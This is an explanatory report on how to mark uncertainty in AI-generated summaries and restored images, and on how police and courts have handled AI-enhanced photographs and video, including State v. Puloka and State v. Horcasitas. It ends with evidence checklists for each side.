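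The increased belief in false claims with unlabelled photographs supports the earlier concern that marking only some content makes the rest look safer. Fact-checking warnings can have the same effect. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) cites research in which items without a warning gained credibility even after participants had heard how the labelling worked. But Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that when Altay and Gilardi put AI labels on some news headlines, they found no such change for the unlabelled ones.

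Experiments on whole texts also give mixed results. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that a representative sample of British adults rated an article as less accurate if it had an AI label. But in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), 1,601 Americans read AI-written arguments about public policy, and labeling the arguments as AI-written did not significantly change how persuasive they were. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers of research abstracts reported more trust when they knew how much AI had contributed, even if it had written the whole abstract.

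A label can make readers rate a text lower without changing how much it influences them, and in some settings disclosure raises trust. People also like labels more than these results justify. In the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues, 76 percent of those who had seen the labels wanted them on real platforms.

### Highlighting doubtful words

More specific marks can work much better. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) asked 120 people to use an AI search tool to choose between pairs of cars. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. For the last pair, the tool's first answer often gave the wrong cargo space.

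When the answer was plain text, 26 percent of people chose the right car, compared with 53 percent when low-confidence numbers were in red and 58 percent when high-confidence numbers were in green as well. The improvement came mostly from people checking. Among those who asked for the whole comparison in their first query, 2 of the 19 without highlights asked a useful follow-up question, compared with 15 of the 31 with highlights. Even with highlights, about half of these people didn't check. The researchers had set up the task so that the tool would usually highlight the error, which a real detector often wouldn't.

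The tool coloured a number red if the language model had given it a probability of 50 percent or less. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, gave 30 programmers AI-written code with highlights based on the same kind of probability, and found no benefit. A model may give a function's name a low probability because many other names would do equally well, and the highlight then directs the programmer to a name that has nothing wrong with it.

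Highlighting the code that people were likely to change made the programmers faster and their edits more targeted. This was close to a best case, because the predictions came from nine other programmers who had already corrected the same code. Still, it suggests that highlights should mark what the reader needs to check. In a summary, they should mark words the source doesn't support, including those the model generated with high confidence.

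*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) reports weaker results from 400 people who solved logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar. Participants answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o that was sometimes wrong, and answered again. The advice came in one of four forms: plain, with a permanent disclaimer, with uncertain words highlighted, or worded to imply an answer without stating it.

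The three changes made people follow advice less often, whether it was good or bad. Highlighting had the smallest effect on reliance. Only the disclaimer made people better at deciding when to follow the advice, and only on the logic problems. In some conditions, people became more confident after wrongly following or rejecting the advice.

The experiments' results probably differed partly because the car buyers could run another search, while nobody could count the beans hidden in the middle of the jar. A highlight is more useful when the reader can check what it covers. If the software keeps the transcript, someone reading a summary can check a highlighted word against it. But viewers of a restored face usually can't check an outlined mouth, so the outline serves only as a warning not to rely on that part of the image.

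### Hedges and numbers

First-person hedges seem to reduce overreliance. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, in which 404 people answered medical questions, some with help from an AI search engine. When the search engine's answers began with phrases like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, although they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges like "It's not clear, but" had weaker effects that weren't statistically significant.

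In a summary, a hedge should go beside the doubtful word. "I'm not sure, but Luis will call the supplier" could mean that the call itself is in doubt. "Someone, possibly Luis, will call the supplier" limits the doubt to the name.

A model's hedges are an unreliable guide to its confidence. In *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), GPT-4o's answers to one set of science questions had an average probability of 68 percent when they contained "almost certain" and 71 percent when they contained "I think". For the older GPT-3.5 Turbo, the figures were 56 percent for "quite sure" and 96 percent for "but I think". Newer models may be more consistent, but a developer can avoid the problem by defining each phrase in advance, as the intelligence directive does with "likely". An answer without a hedge may still be uncertain, because *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found that language models systematically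 failed to express their uncertainty.

Numbers are less vague than words, but readers may find them distracting. The programmers in the study by Vasconcelos and colleagues strongly preferred shading to exact probabilities. Readers also need to know what a number measures. "40% likely to be Luis; speaker not identified" separates the chance that the claim is true from what the recording shows, but it is too long to repeat throughout a summary. A simple mark that shows the number when selected would serve most readers better.

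### The source beside the result

A link to the source lets readers check the mark. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes a large experiment that separated the effects of explanations, source citations and visible inconsistencies. Explanations alone made people rely more on the AI's answers, whether right or wrong. People overrelied less when answers cited sources or when the explanations of wrong answers contained inconsistencies. This suggests that linking an inferred sentence to the relevant passage is more important than giving a persuasive reason for the inference.

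*Traceable Text* (2024) links individual phrases in a summary to passages in the source, and reports a test with readers of patient records. The software finds the links with separate prompts, so they show where a reader can check a phrase, which may not be where the model got it. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) shows each sentence on a coloured card. If the source supports three claims in a sentence but has too little evidence for a fourth, three quarters of the card has the colour for "supported" and the rest has another. Selecting the card shows the separate claims, so the reader doesn't have to guess which one is in doubt.

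None of the experiments above tested marking part of a photograph, showing viewers several restorations of one source, or leaving part of an image blurred. Designers working with images therefore have to rely on results for text and for labels on whole pictures.

### One sentence and one photograph in three formats

Suppose a family restores an old street photograph to find the house where a grandparent lived. The house number starts with a clear 2, but the second digit is blurred and could be a 3 or an 8. The software draws a sharp 8. The table shows three ways to present both this digit and the museum summary's sentence about the phone call.

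| Format | Summary sentence | Restored photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Mark on the part | "Luis will call the supplier", with "Luis" shaded and a note: "speaker not identified" | A sharp 28, with an outline around the 8 |
| Source beside the result | "Luis will call the supplier", followed by the transcript's "I can do that" from an unidentified voice | A sharp 28, with an enlargement of the original blurred number below it |
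| Gap | "Someone will call the supplier (speaker unclear)" | A sharp 2 followed by the original blur |

The shading and the outline show readers where to look, but the guess is still the easiest thing to remember. A family member glancing at the photograph may go straight to number 28. The shading also disappears if someone pastes the sentence into an email as plain text.

Showing the source lets the reader see how weak the evidence is. This works well for the sentence, because anyone can see that the transcript doesn't name the speaker. It may work less well for the photograph, because someone who has just seen a sharp 8 might also see an 8 in the blur. The software could reduce this risk by showing the blurred original first.

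A gap is the safest format for both the image and the summary if people copy them, but it can leave out useful information. A caption within the image could give the house number as 23 or 28, so that the family can visit both houses. The summary could link to the moment in the recording when someone offers to call, so that a colleague who knows the voices can fill in the name.

### Supported choices and guesses

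The experiments give reasonable support for highlighting specific details that readers can check, putting first-person hedges on doubtful answers, and linking to the source. They give little support for highlighting words only because the model gave them a low probability. They also suggest that a general AI label shouldn't be the only mark, because people may use it to judge whether the content is true.

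It is still unclear whether an outline, shading or blur works best for marking part of an image. Showing several restorations might make viewers more cautious, or might just let them choose the one they expected. It is also unclear whether people leave a gap open or fill it from memory. Most of these experiments were short, so they provide little evidence about whether people still notice a mark after seeing it every day for a year. The median participant in the study by Höltervennhoff and colleagues finished in 10 minutes.

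A developer could test some of these choices by showing different groups the same photograph with an outline, a blur or no mark, and asking which house they would visit. The test should include correct inferences and unmarked errors as well as marked errors. Otherwise, it would miss the two harms the AI labels caused. They made people believe true claims less and unlabeled false claims more.

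## Enhanced images in police work and in court

Police and courts act on images in ways that are hard to undo, so the analysts who prepare those images had rules about alteration years before generative restoration existed.

### How forensic analysts alter an image

In the United States, much of the guidance comes from the Scientific Working Group on Digital Evidence (SWGDE), whose members include law enforcement agencies that examine video. SWGDE's *Image Processing Guidelines* allow any change to an image if the analyst keeps the original and works on a copy, records each step so that someone with similar training could follow it and extract comparable information, and presents the result as a processed image. *E2825-21*, a guide from the standards body ASTM, sets similar conditions and tells analysts to avoid artifacts that add misleading information.

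A log of the processing steps is more useful than a general label such as "processed," because another analyst can repeat the steps and see what each one changed.

Analysts often enlarge images, and SWGDE's *Fundamentals of Resizing Imagery and Considerations for Legal Proceedings* describes three standard formulas for doing so. Nearest neighbour copies the closest recorded pixel. Bilinear interpolation averages four neighbouring pixels, giving closer ones more weight, and bicubic interpolation uses sixteen. If an analyst doubles the length of a two-pixel row with values 0 and 200, nearest neighbour gives 0, 0, 200, 200 and bilinear gives 0, 50, 150, 200. Neither formula can show what lay between the two pixels, but different programs using the same formula should give similar results.

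The choice of formula still matters. For a small object, such as a weapon in someone's hand, SWGDE suggests nearest neighbour because it distorts the shape less and doesn't exaggerate how much detail the camera recorded. The enlarged pixels appear as visible squares, so viewers can see that the image was enlarged, even in a screenshot. But the squares can make a curved object look angular, so bicubic interpolation may be better for larger objects.

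Analysts can also reverse blur if they can describe its cause mathematically, as with some kinds of motion blur. The *Guidelines* warn that no filter can replace information that is completely gone.

SWGDE is more cautious about machine learning. Its resizing guide doesn't ban the tools, but says it can be "challenging to identify what processes were applied" and to repeat them accurately. This version dates from 2022, and SWGDE still listed it as current in July 2026.

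In *When AI Invents the Pixels*, a guide for defence lawyers, Resch objects that the same AI tool can produce different results from the same video. A developer could fix this by recording the software version, settings and random seed, but a repeatable result can still be wrong. The network described earlier that turned a handwritten 4 into a 9 did so every time. Interpolation has the further advantage that its output depends only on the recorded pixels and a formula that anyone can read.

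The log should also include the versions the analyst threw away. Suppose a model draws a gun in a blurred hand one time in ten. Over 20 runs, the chance of at least one picture with a gun is about 88 percent, and an analyst who kept only the clearest picture might present the gun in good faith. Resch tells lawyers to ask whether the analyst made several attempts and why they chose this one.

Some practitioners think forensic work can't avoid AI. Forensic Focus' *Can AI Be Used for Forensics and Investigations?* points out that most recent advances in image and video analysis use AI, and argues for allowing it in some contexts with tight safeguards. That seems right for tasks whose results a person can check. If software searches 40 hours of footage for a red car, an officer can look at the frames it finds, though the officer won't know about any it missed. But an officer who receives a restored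 face can check it only against the blurred image it came from.

### Enhanced images as leads

Police often want an image only as a lead, such as a face for a poster or a number plate to look up. In a guide for forensic laboratories, SWGDE defines a lead as information that should not be the sole basis for a criminal charge or a submission in court. The guide doesn't cover video that police process only for leads, so its safeguards don't apply at the stage when officers may be most tempted to try a generative tool.

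There is a reasonable case for looser rules when police use enhanced images as leads. A lead only tells officers where to look, and a wrong one may do little harm if they check it properly.

A single restored picture can cause police to miss the right lead. Suppose a number plate has three unclear characters, and each could be one of two letters. Eight plates are possible, and a search of vehicle records by colour and model might leave only one. A restored picture would show just one of the eight, and officers would have no reason to look up the others.

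A wrong lead can also affect later evidence. A witness who sees a restored face on a poster may remember that face when officers ask them to identify someone. Officers can't recover the witness's original memory, even if they still have the original photograph.

Enhancing an image can also make a face recognition search miss the right person. A face recognition system converts each face into a list of numbers and returns the people in its database whose numbers are closest. NIST's *Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence tools for Image Processing* (2026), a short guide for people who run such searches, gives an example. A search with an image from a security camera returned the subject's police photograph with a low score. After a generative tool had enlarged and sharpened the image, the photograph no longer appeared among the candidates. The tool had changed the shape of the mouth and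 added detail and colour around the mouth and eyes.

Restored faces can also produce high match scores for the wrong people. NIST advises "extreme caution" with restoration tools rather than forbidding them, and requires anyone judging a possible match to compare the candidate with the original image.

This rule prevents a circular check. The search picks candidates that resemble the restored face, so comparing them with that face again will show a resemblance, including in features the software invented.

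The rule can't make a poor original more informative, though. If the features visible in the blurred image fit one person in 1,000, about 1,000 people in a database of a million will fit it. A search with the restored face will tend to favour those who also resemble the invented details. A reviewer could truthfully report that the top candidate is consistent with the original without knowing that about 999 other people are too. The reviewer should therefore also report how distinctive the visible features are.

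The NIST guide says there is no known research on how much investigators use generative tools with face recognition.

### Photographs that police post online

In September 2026, police in Auckland posted a photograph of an officer and three music shop workers with a bass guitar that police had recovered more than three years after it was stolen. The post described it as a Fender worth $4,299, but the instrument in the picture had the logo of Squier, Fender's budget brand. One commenter pointed out that a Squier was worth only $600.

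Police deleted a Facebook post with an AI-altered photograph of a stolen bass after the broadcaster RNZ asked about it, according to News Wire's *Police used AI to alter a Facebook photo of a stolen guitar* (2026), an AI-written article that draws on RNZ's reporting. Police said the photograph was "genuine", but that a staff member had broken the rules by using AI to "enhance the focus". The shop's manager said that the bass really was a Fender, and that police had used AI because it looked too blurry in the original.

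New Zealand's police policy tells staff to label AI output and name the tool unless there is a clear operational reason not to. A label naming the tool would have met that requirement, but the public would still have seen the wrong brand. The mistake did little harm because officers had already identified the bass by its serial number. If police had been using the picture to find the owner, someone who had lost a Fender might have scrolled past it.

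Rules alone may not stop staff from using the most convenient tool. *Police say they're assessing how to use emerging technology* (Pennington, 2026) cites official documents showing that New Zealand police broke their own safeguards on generative AI several times during investigations in 2024 and 2025. According to News Wire, police also stopped a trial of the transcription tool Whisper because of misuse, then restarted it six months later. They acknowledged that switching Whisper off had made staff more likely to use unapproved tools. A police force that bans AI enhancement should therefore give its staff an easy way to get a conventional enlargement.

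The same month, Sheriff Drew Robinson of Martin County, North Carolina, announced that his office would no longer use AI to enhance photographs of suspects. The office had posted an AI-altered image to help identify people connected with a break-in at the East Carolina Motor Speedway, then took it down (Weston, 2026, *Martin County Sheriff's Office will no longer use artificial intelligence*).

The ban is sensible for the same reason that a missing-person poster should show the blurred original, even though it may produce fewer tips.

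Cosmetic edits can also change what an evidence photograph shows or make people doubt it. In 2025, police in Westbrook, Maine, used a photo-editing app to add the department's patch to an evidence photograph. Bangor Daily News (2025) reported that the app turned words on the packages into gibberish, shrank some packages and removed other items. In Arkansas, according to Police1, people questioned whether a drug arrest and the evidence were real after a sheriff's office used AI to tidy the background of a photograph of the bust.

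Labels don't necessarily prevent this suspicion. In June 2026, Vancouver police posted an image of seized drugs and cash labelled "made with AI". The post drew a backlash from some commenters, and the police then replaced the image. *Vancouver police explain ‘made with AI’ image of seized drugs, cash* (Steacy, 2026) describes the department's attempt to explain the original image. Readers can't tell from "made with AI" whether the software changed the lighting or generated the drugs.

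Sometimes police could take another photograph instead of enhancing a poor one with AI. Police1's *Texas police review AI use after edited mugshot draws scrutiny* describes officers who sharpened a suspect's blurry booking photo with AI before sending it to the press. If she was still in custody, taking a second photograph would have been safer.

### State v. Puloka

The leading US ruling on AI-enhanced video concerns roughly ten seconds of blurry, low-resolution footage of a shooting, which a bystander in Washington State filmed on an iPhone. Three people died, and prosecutors charged a man named Puloka with murder. According to Casebriefsco's *State v. Puloka*, he claimed the video would show him trying to calm the situation before he had to shoot in self-defence.

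The defence hired Brian Racherbaeumer, a videographer and filmmaker who had worked with video since 1993. He processed the footage with Topaz Video AI, which sharpened and smoothed edges, and then with Adobe Premiere Pro. He told the court that he had no forensic training. He didn't know what videos the software had been trained on or whether it used generative AI, and he agreed that its algorithms were opaque and proprietary.

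The prosecution called Grant Fredericks, a certified forensic video analyst who had testified in court about 300 times in ten years, about half of them for the defence. He said that Topaz had increased the number of pixels roughly sixteenfold, changed the shapes and colours of objects, and both added and removed information.

The software had also hidden evidence of how the phone stored the video. To save space, phones store some frames in full and others partly as changes from neighbouring frames. An analyst judging a small movement needs to know which frames are which. Fredericks said the enhanced version made this analysis impossible.

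A sixteenfold increase means that the picture became, for example, four times as wide and four times as high, with about 15 new pixels for every one the camera recorded. Ordinary interpolation to the same size would add just as many. Resch suggests using this number in cross-examination, and it does sound damning, but a well-prepared witness could make the comparison with interpolation, so a lawyer should concentrate on where the new values come from.

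Washington courts apply the Frye test, named after a 1923 case, to new scientific techniques. The party offering the evidence must show that the relevant scientific community generally accepts the technique. The outcome therefore depended on which community the judge chose. Video producers use tools like Topaz for commercial and entertainment work, but Fredericks testified that SWGDE had issued warnings about AI enhancement in court and had not approved it, Expert Witness Profiler reports. (The resizing guide's own wording is milder than this suggests.)

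In March 2024, the judge ruled that forensic video analysts were the community whose acceptance mattered. They had not peer-reviewed Topaz, could not reproduce its results and did not generally accept it. The judge also found that the video did not meet the state's requirement that expert testimony be reliable and helpful.

A court can exclude relevant evidence if it is likely to do more harm than good. The judge wrote that the software "uses opaque methods to represent what the AI model 'thinks' should be shown". The risk of unfair prejudice, confusion and a "trial within a trial" about how the model worked far outweighed any slight relevance.

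The jury saw the original video instead, along with the other evidence. It convicted Puloka in May 2024, and the court sentenced him to life without parole in June.

### The case for showing the enhanced video

The defence had a reasonable argument for showing the jury the enhanced video. Jurors who watch a blurred video also fill in what they can't see, and nobody can cross-examine them about it. Showing an enhanced version beside the original would at least let both sides question one interpretation openly. A ten-second shooting is hard to follow in any recording, and a man facing life in prison has a strong claim to show the jury whatever might help.

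The choice of community also makes it hard for new methods to gain acceptance, because forensic analysts have little reason to test a tool that courts don't yet admit, and courts won't admit it until analysts have tested it.

However, the defence could have tested the tool by filming actors performing different versions of the disputed movement, degrading the footage to match the phone's, and counting how often Topaz restored the right version. It offered no validation tests and no scientific publications supporting the forensic use of such tools. A claim of self-defence can depend on a hand or a weapon only a few pixels wide, and a restoration model relies heavily on its prior for details that small.

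The defence also had a better way to present its interpretation, because its other expert, Matt Nodel, could base his testimony on the original video. An enhanced video can show an inferred arm as if the camera had recorded it. An expert who says "I think this shape is a raised arm" is also making an inference, but the jury knows whose inference it is, and the other side can ask for the reasons.

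The exclusion rule also protects defendants in other cases. If courts admitted a filmmaker's enhancement from the defence, prosecutors could introduce one that added a weapon to a defendant's hand.

### Other rulings and the question of what counts as a copy

*Puloka* is a trial court's decision, so it doesn't bind other judges. When Resch wrote in late 2025, no published US decision had approved generative enhancement as trial evidence, and no appeal court had reversed *Puloka*. But many trial rulings go unpublished, so the published decisions don't show how often judges admit enhanced video, especially when nobody objects.

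Older disputes show that courts can reject much simpler processing. In the 2021 trial of Kyle Rittenhouse in Wisconsin, prosecutors wanted to enlarge an image with an iPad's pinch-to-zoom feature. The defence objected that nobody had explained the method to the jury, and the judge agreed. In the 2004 case *Rodd v. Raritan Radiologic Associates*, the court first allowed enlarged copies of medical films but later found that magnification had distorted them. Experts on both sides had trouble interpreting the enlargements. SWGDE, which describes both cases, also warns that a courtroom screen may resize an image again, using a method nobody in the room chose.

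Lawyers can also dispute whether an enhanced video counts as a duplicate. Under the federal rules, a duplicate is generally as admissible as the original, but it has to reproduce the original accurately. A copy in a different file format may qualify. Resch argues that a generatively upscaled video doesn't, because upscaling adds invented detail and discards some of what the camera recorded.

The classification changes what the party offering the video has to prove. If that party can't rely on the rule for duplicates, it must usually offer the video as expert evidence or as a visual aid. It then has to show either that the method is reliable or that the picture fairly represents what it is meant to show. Resch advises the defence to make clear that it wants the jury to see the original. Otherwise, the prosecution can produce the raw file and say the problem is solved.

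Many US courts assess expert evidence under the broader Daubert test, which considers factors such as testing and known error rates as well as general acceptance. A developer with good validation results might therefore get enhanced video admitted, which the defence in *Puloka* failed to do. The error rate would have to be measured on the kind of detail in dispute, not on whole frames.

### State v. Horcasitas

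In 2021, Gabriel Horcasitas shot and killed Christopher Pelkey during a road rage confrontation in Arizona. At the 2025 sentencing, Pelkey's sister, Stacey Wales, played a video in which an AI likeness of Pelkey spoke to the court in words she had written. Her lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, hesitated because she had never heard of anyone doing this in an Arizona court, according to OPB's *After an Arizona man was shot* (2025). After seeing the video, Gattuso expected it to affect everyone, including Horcasitas.

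The figure in the video disclosed that it was a version of Pelkey "recreated through AI". It also called the video "a true representation" of who Pelkey was, and told Horcasitas, "I believe in forgiveness".

The judge, Todd Lang, responded, "I loved that AI." He called the forgiveness genuine and said it reflected the character he had heard about that day. Lang sentenced Horcasitas to 10.5 years for manslaughter, the maximum. Prosecutors had asked for 9 years and the defence for 7, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Victim Video Voids Arizona Manslaughter Sentence* (2026), which quotes the appeal court's opinion at length.

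Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026) reports that, on appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly the sister's work and no different from other videos that courts see at sentencing. The state also argued that the video was reliable because Wales had been close to Pelkey, her brother, and believed he would have said these things. It added that the message was consistent with something Pelkey had written, which his brother read to the court.

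In September 2026, the Arizona Court of Appeals upheld Horcasitas's conviction but threw out his manslaughter sentence. *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair* (Brown, 2026) explains that the court reviewed the video only for fundamental error because Horcasitas had not objected at the hearing. The court found such an error because the likeness of Pelkey presented his sister's imagined statements as his own, though the real footage of him was acceptable. The court said this "erases the interpretive distance" between what a family believes and what the victim thought. The judges wrote that "[n]o disclaimer could cure" the error of claiming that the likeness was a true representation.

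Horcasitas received a longer sentence than either side had requested, even though the likeness spoke of forgiveness. The appeal court said there was "no question" that the video had affected the sentence, though it couldn't tell precisely how. Wales told the news site 404 Media that Lang had spoken for about half an hour and mentioned the video once, but Bot Mutiny notes that the excerpt in the opinion refers to it several times.

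### What disclosure could not do

Lang knew that the figure was artificial and still treated its forgiveness as Pelkey's. The disclosure described how Wales had made the video, but he needed to keep in mind whose opinions he was hearing. "Stacey Wales wrote these words" would have been a more useful mark than "recreated through AI", although a lifelike face saying "I" could still have led him to attribute the words to Pelkey.

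Wales now plans to read the same words at the new hearing. This solves the problem in a way no caption could, because the judge will see a sister describing what she thinks her brother would have said. He can consider both her closeness to Pelkey and her wish to influence the sentence.

Source material limits a restored image more than it limits a simulated speaker. Even a badly blurred video rules out some scenes, and a viewer can compare the restored version with the original. Pelkey's photographs and voice recordings limited how the simulated figure looked and sounded, but they couldn't determine what he would have said to the man who killed him, which even a better camera could not have recorded.

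The recreated voice in the documentary about Jaime falls between the two, because Jaime had written the words. The words were the part of the Pelkey video that mattered to the sentencing, and they had the least support.

*Horcasitas* weakens the argument that a judge can admit any AI picture as long as everyone knows what it is. It doesn't show that disclosure always fails, because it concerns an invented statement at a sentencing hearing, and the court didn't decide whether a jury may see an enhanced recording with a label.

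### Proposed Rule 707

US federal rule-makers published proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 for comment in August 2025. It would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert and the same conclusion from a human witness would count as expert testimony. The judge could admit the evidence only if it met the standard for experts, which requires sufficient facts and reliable methods that suit the case. The proposal exempts the output of simple scientific instruments.

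Under such a rule, a party offering an AI-enhanced video would have to show that the software was reliable for clarifying video. It would not be enough for a police officer to play the video and say that the software had made it clearer. The rule would have made little difference in a case like *Puloka*, where the defence called a witness to explain the enhancement and the judge examined the method anyway.

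Critics objected that existing rules already allow judges to exclude unreliable output, and that the new rule might encourage parties to leave out the expert, since it describes how to get machine evidence admitted without one. That would hurt the other side, which can't cross-examine software. The exemption for simple instruments could also cause arguments. A thermometer clearly qualifies, but a phone camera that sharpens each picture with a learned model might not.

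The proposal also does little about deepfakes that someone presents as genuine recordings, where the dispute is about authenticity rather than a method's reliability. It went back for further study in 2026, so federal judges still handle enhanced images under the existing rules.

### How jurors may react

Experiments on video playback suggest that an altered version can still mislead people who also see the original. In 2016, Eugene Caruso and colleagues found that people who watched a recorded killing in slow motion were more likely to judge it intentional than people who watched it at normal speed. Slow motion gave viewers the impression that the shooter had more time to think. Showing both versions reduced this effect but didn't remove it.

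Slow motion adds no invented objects, and viewers can easily recognize it. Generative enhancement may be harder to discount, because a viewer who has seen a sharp image of a gun has to remember that the gun came from the software. But jurors hear opposing experts and discuss the evidence, which might make them more careful than people watching alone.

A useful experiment would show mock jurors the original video, the enhanced video, or both, and ask what they saw in the person's hand before asking for a verdict. Until a court has such evidence for the kind of exhibit it is considering, showing the original first is a sensible precaution.

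### A checklist for each side

Someone who wants to use an enhanced image as evidence should:

1. Keep the original file untouched and give the other side a copy with its metadata.
2. Record the software, its version, the settings and the random seed, and disclose every version made, including the discarded ones.
3. Try a standard enlargement first, and explain why it wasn't enough.
4. Identify which of the disputed details the original establishes and which the software supplied.
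5. Test the software on footage with similar lighting, resolution and blur where the true scene is known, and report how often it gets that kind of detail wrong.
6. Show other versions that fit the original if they could change the decision.
7. Call a witness who can explain the method, and consider whether that witness could make the same point from the original alone.
8. Check how the courtroom's screen displays both versions.

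Someone who wants to challenge an enhanced image should:

1. Ask for the original file and the project files, not just a playable copy. If the original no longer exists, explain to the court what nobody can now check.
2. Look for waxy skin, lettering or tattoos that change between frames, glasses that merge with a face, and sharp teeth in a mouth that was a blur. Their absence doesn't prove that nobody used AI.
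3. Ask what images the model learned from, and whether anyone has tested it on people who resemble the person in the picture.
4. Find out whether a witness saw the enhanced version before identifying someone, or whether police used it in a face recognition search. If they did, ask for the full list of candidates and for a comparison with the original.
5. Tell the judge that the objection concerns only the enhanced version and that the jury should see the original.
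6. Argue that the enhanced version isn't an accurate copy, so the other side has to show that the method is reliable.
7. Object before the judge or jury relies on the image. Horcasitas didn't, and won a new sentencing hearing only because the appeal court found a fundamental error.
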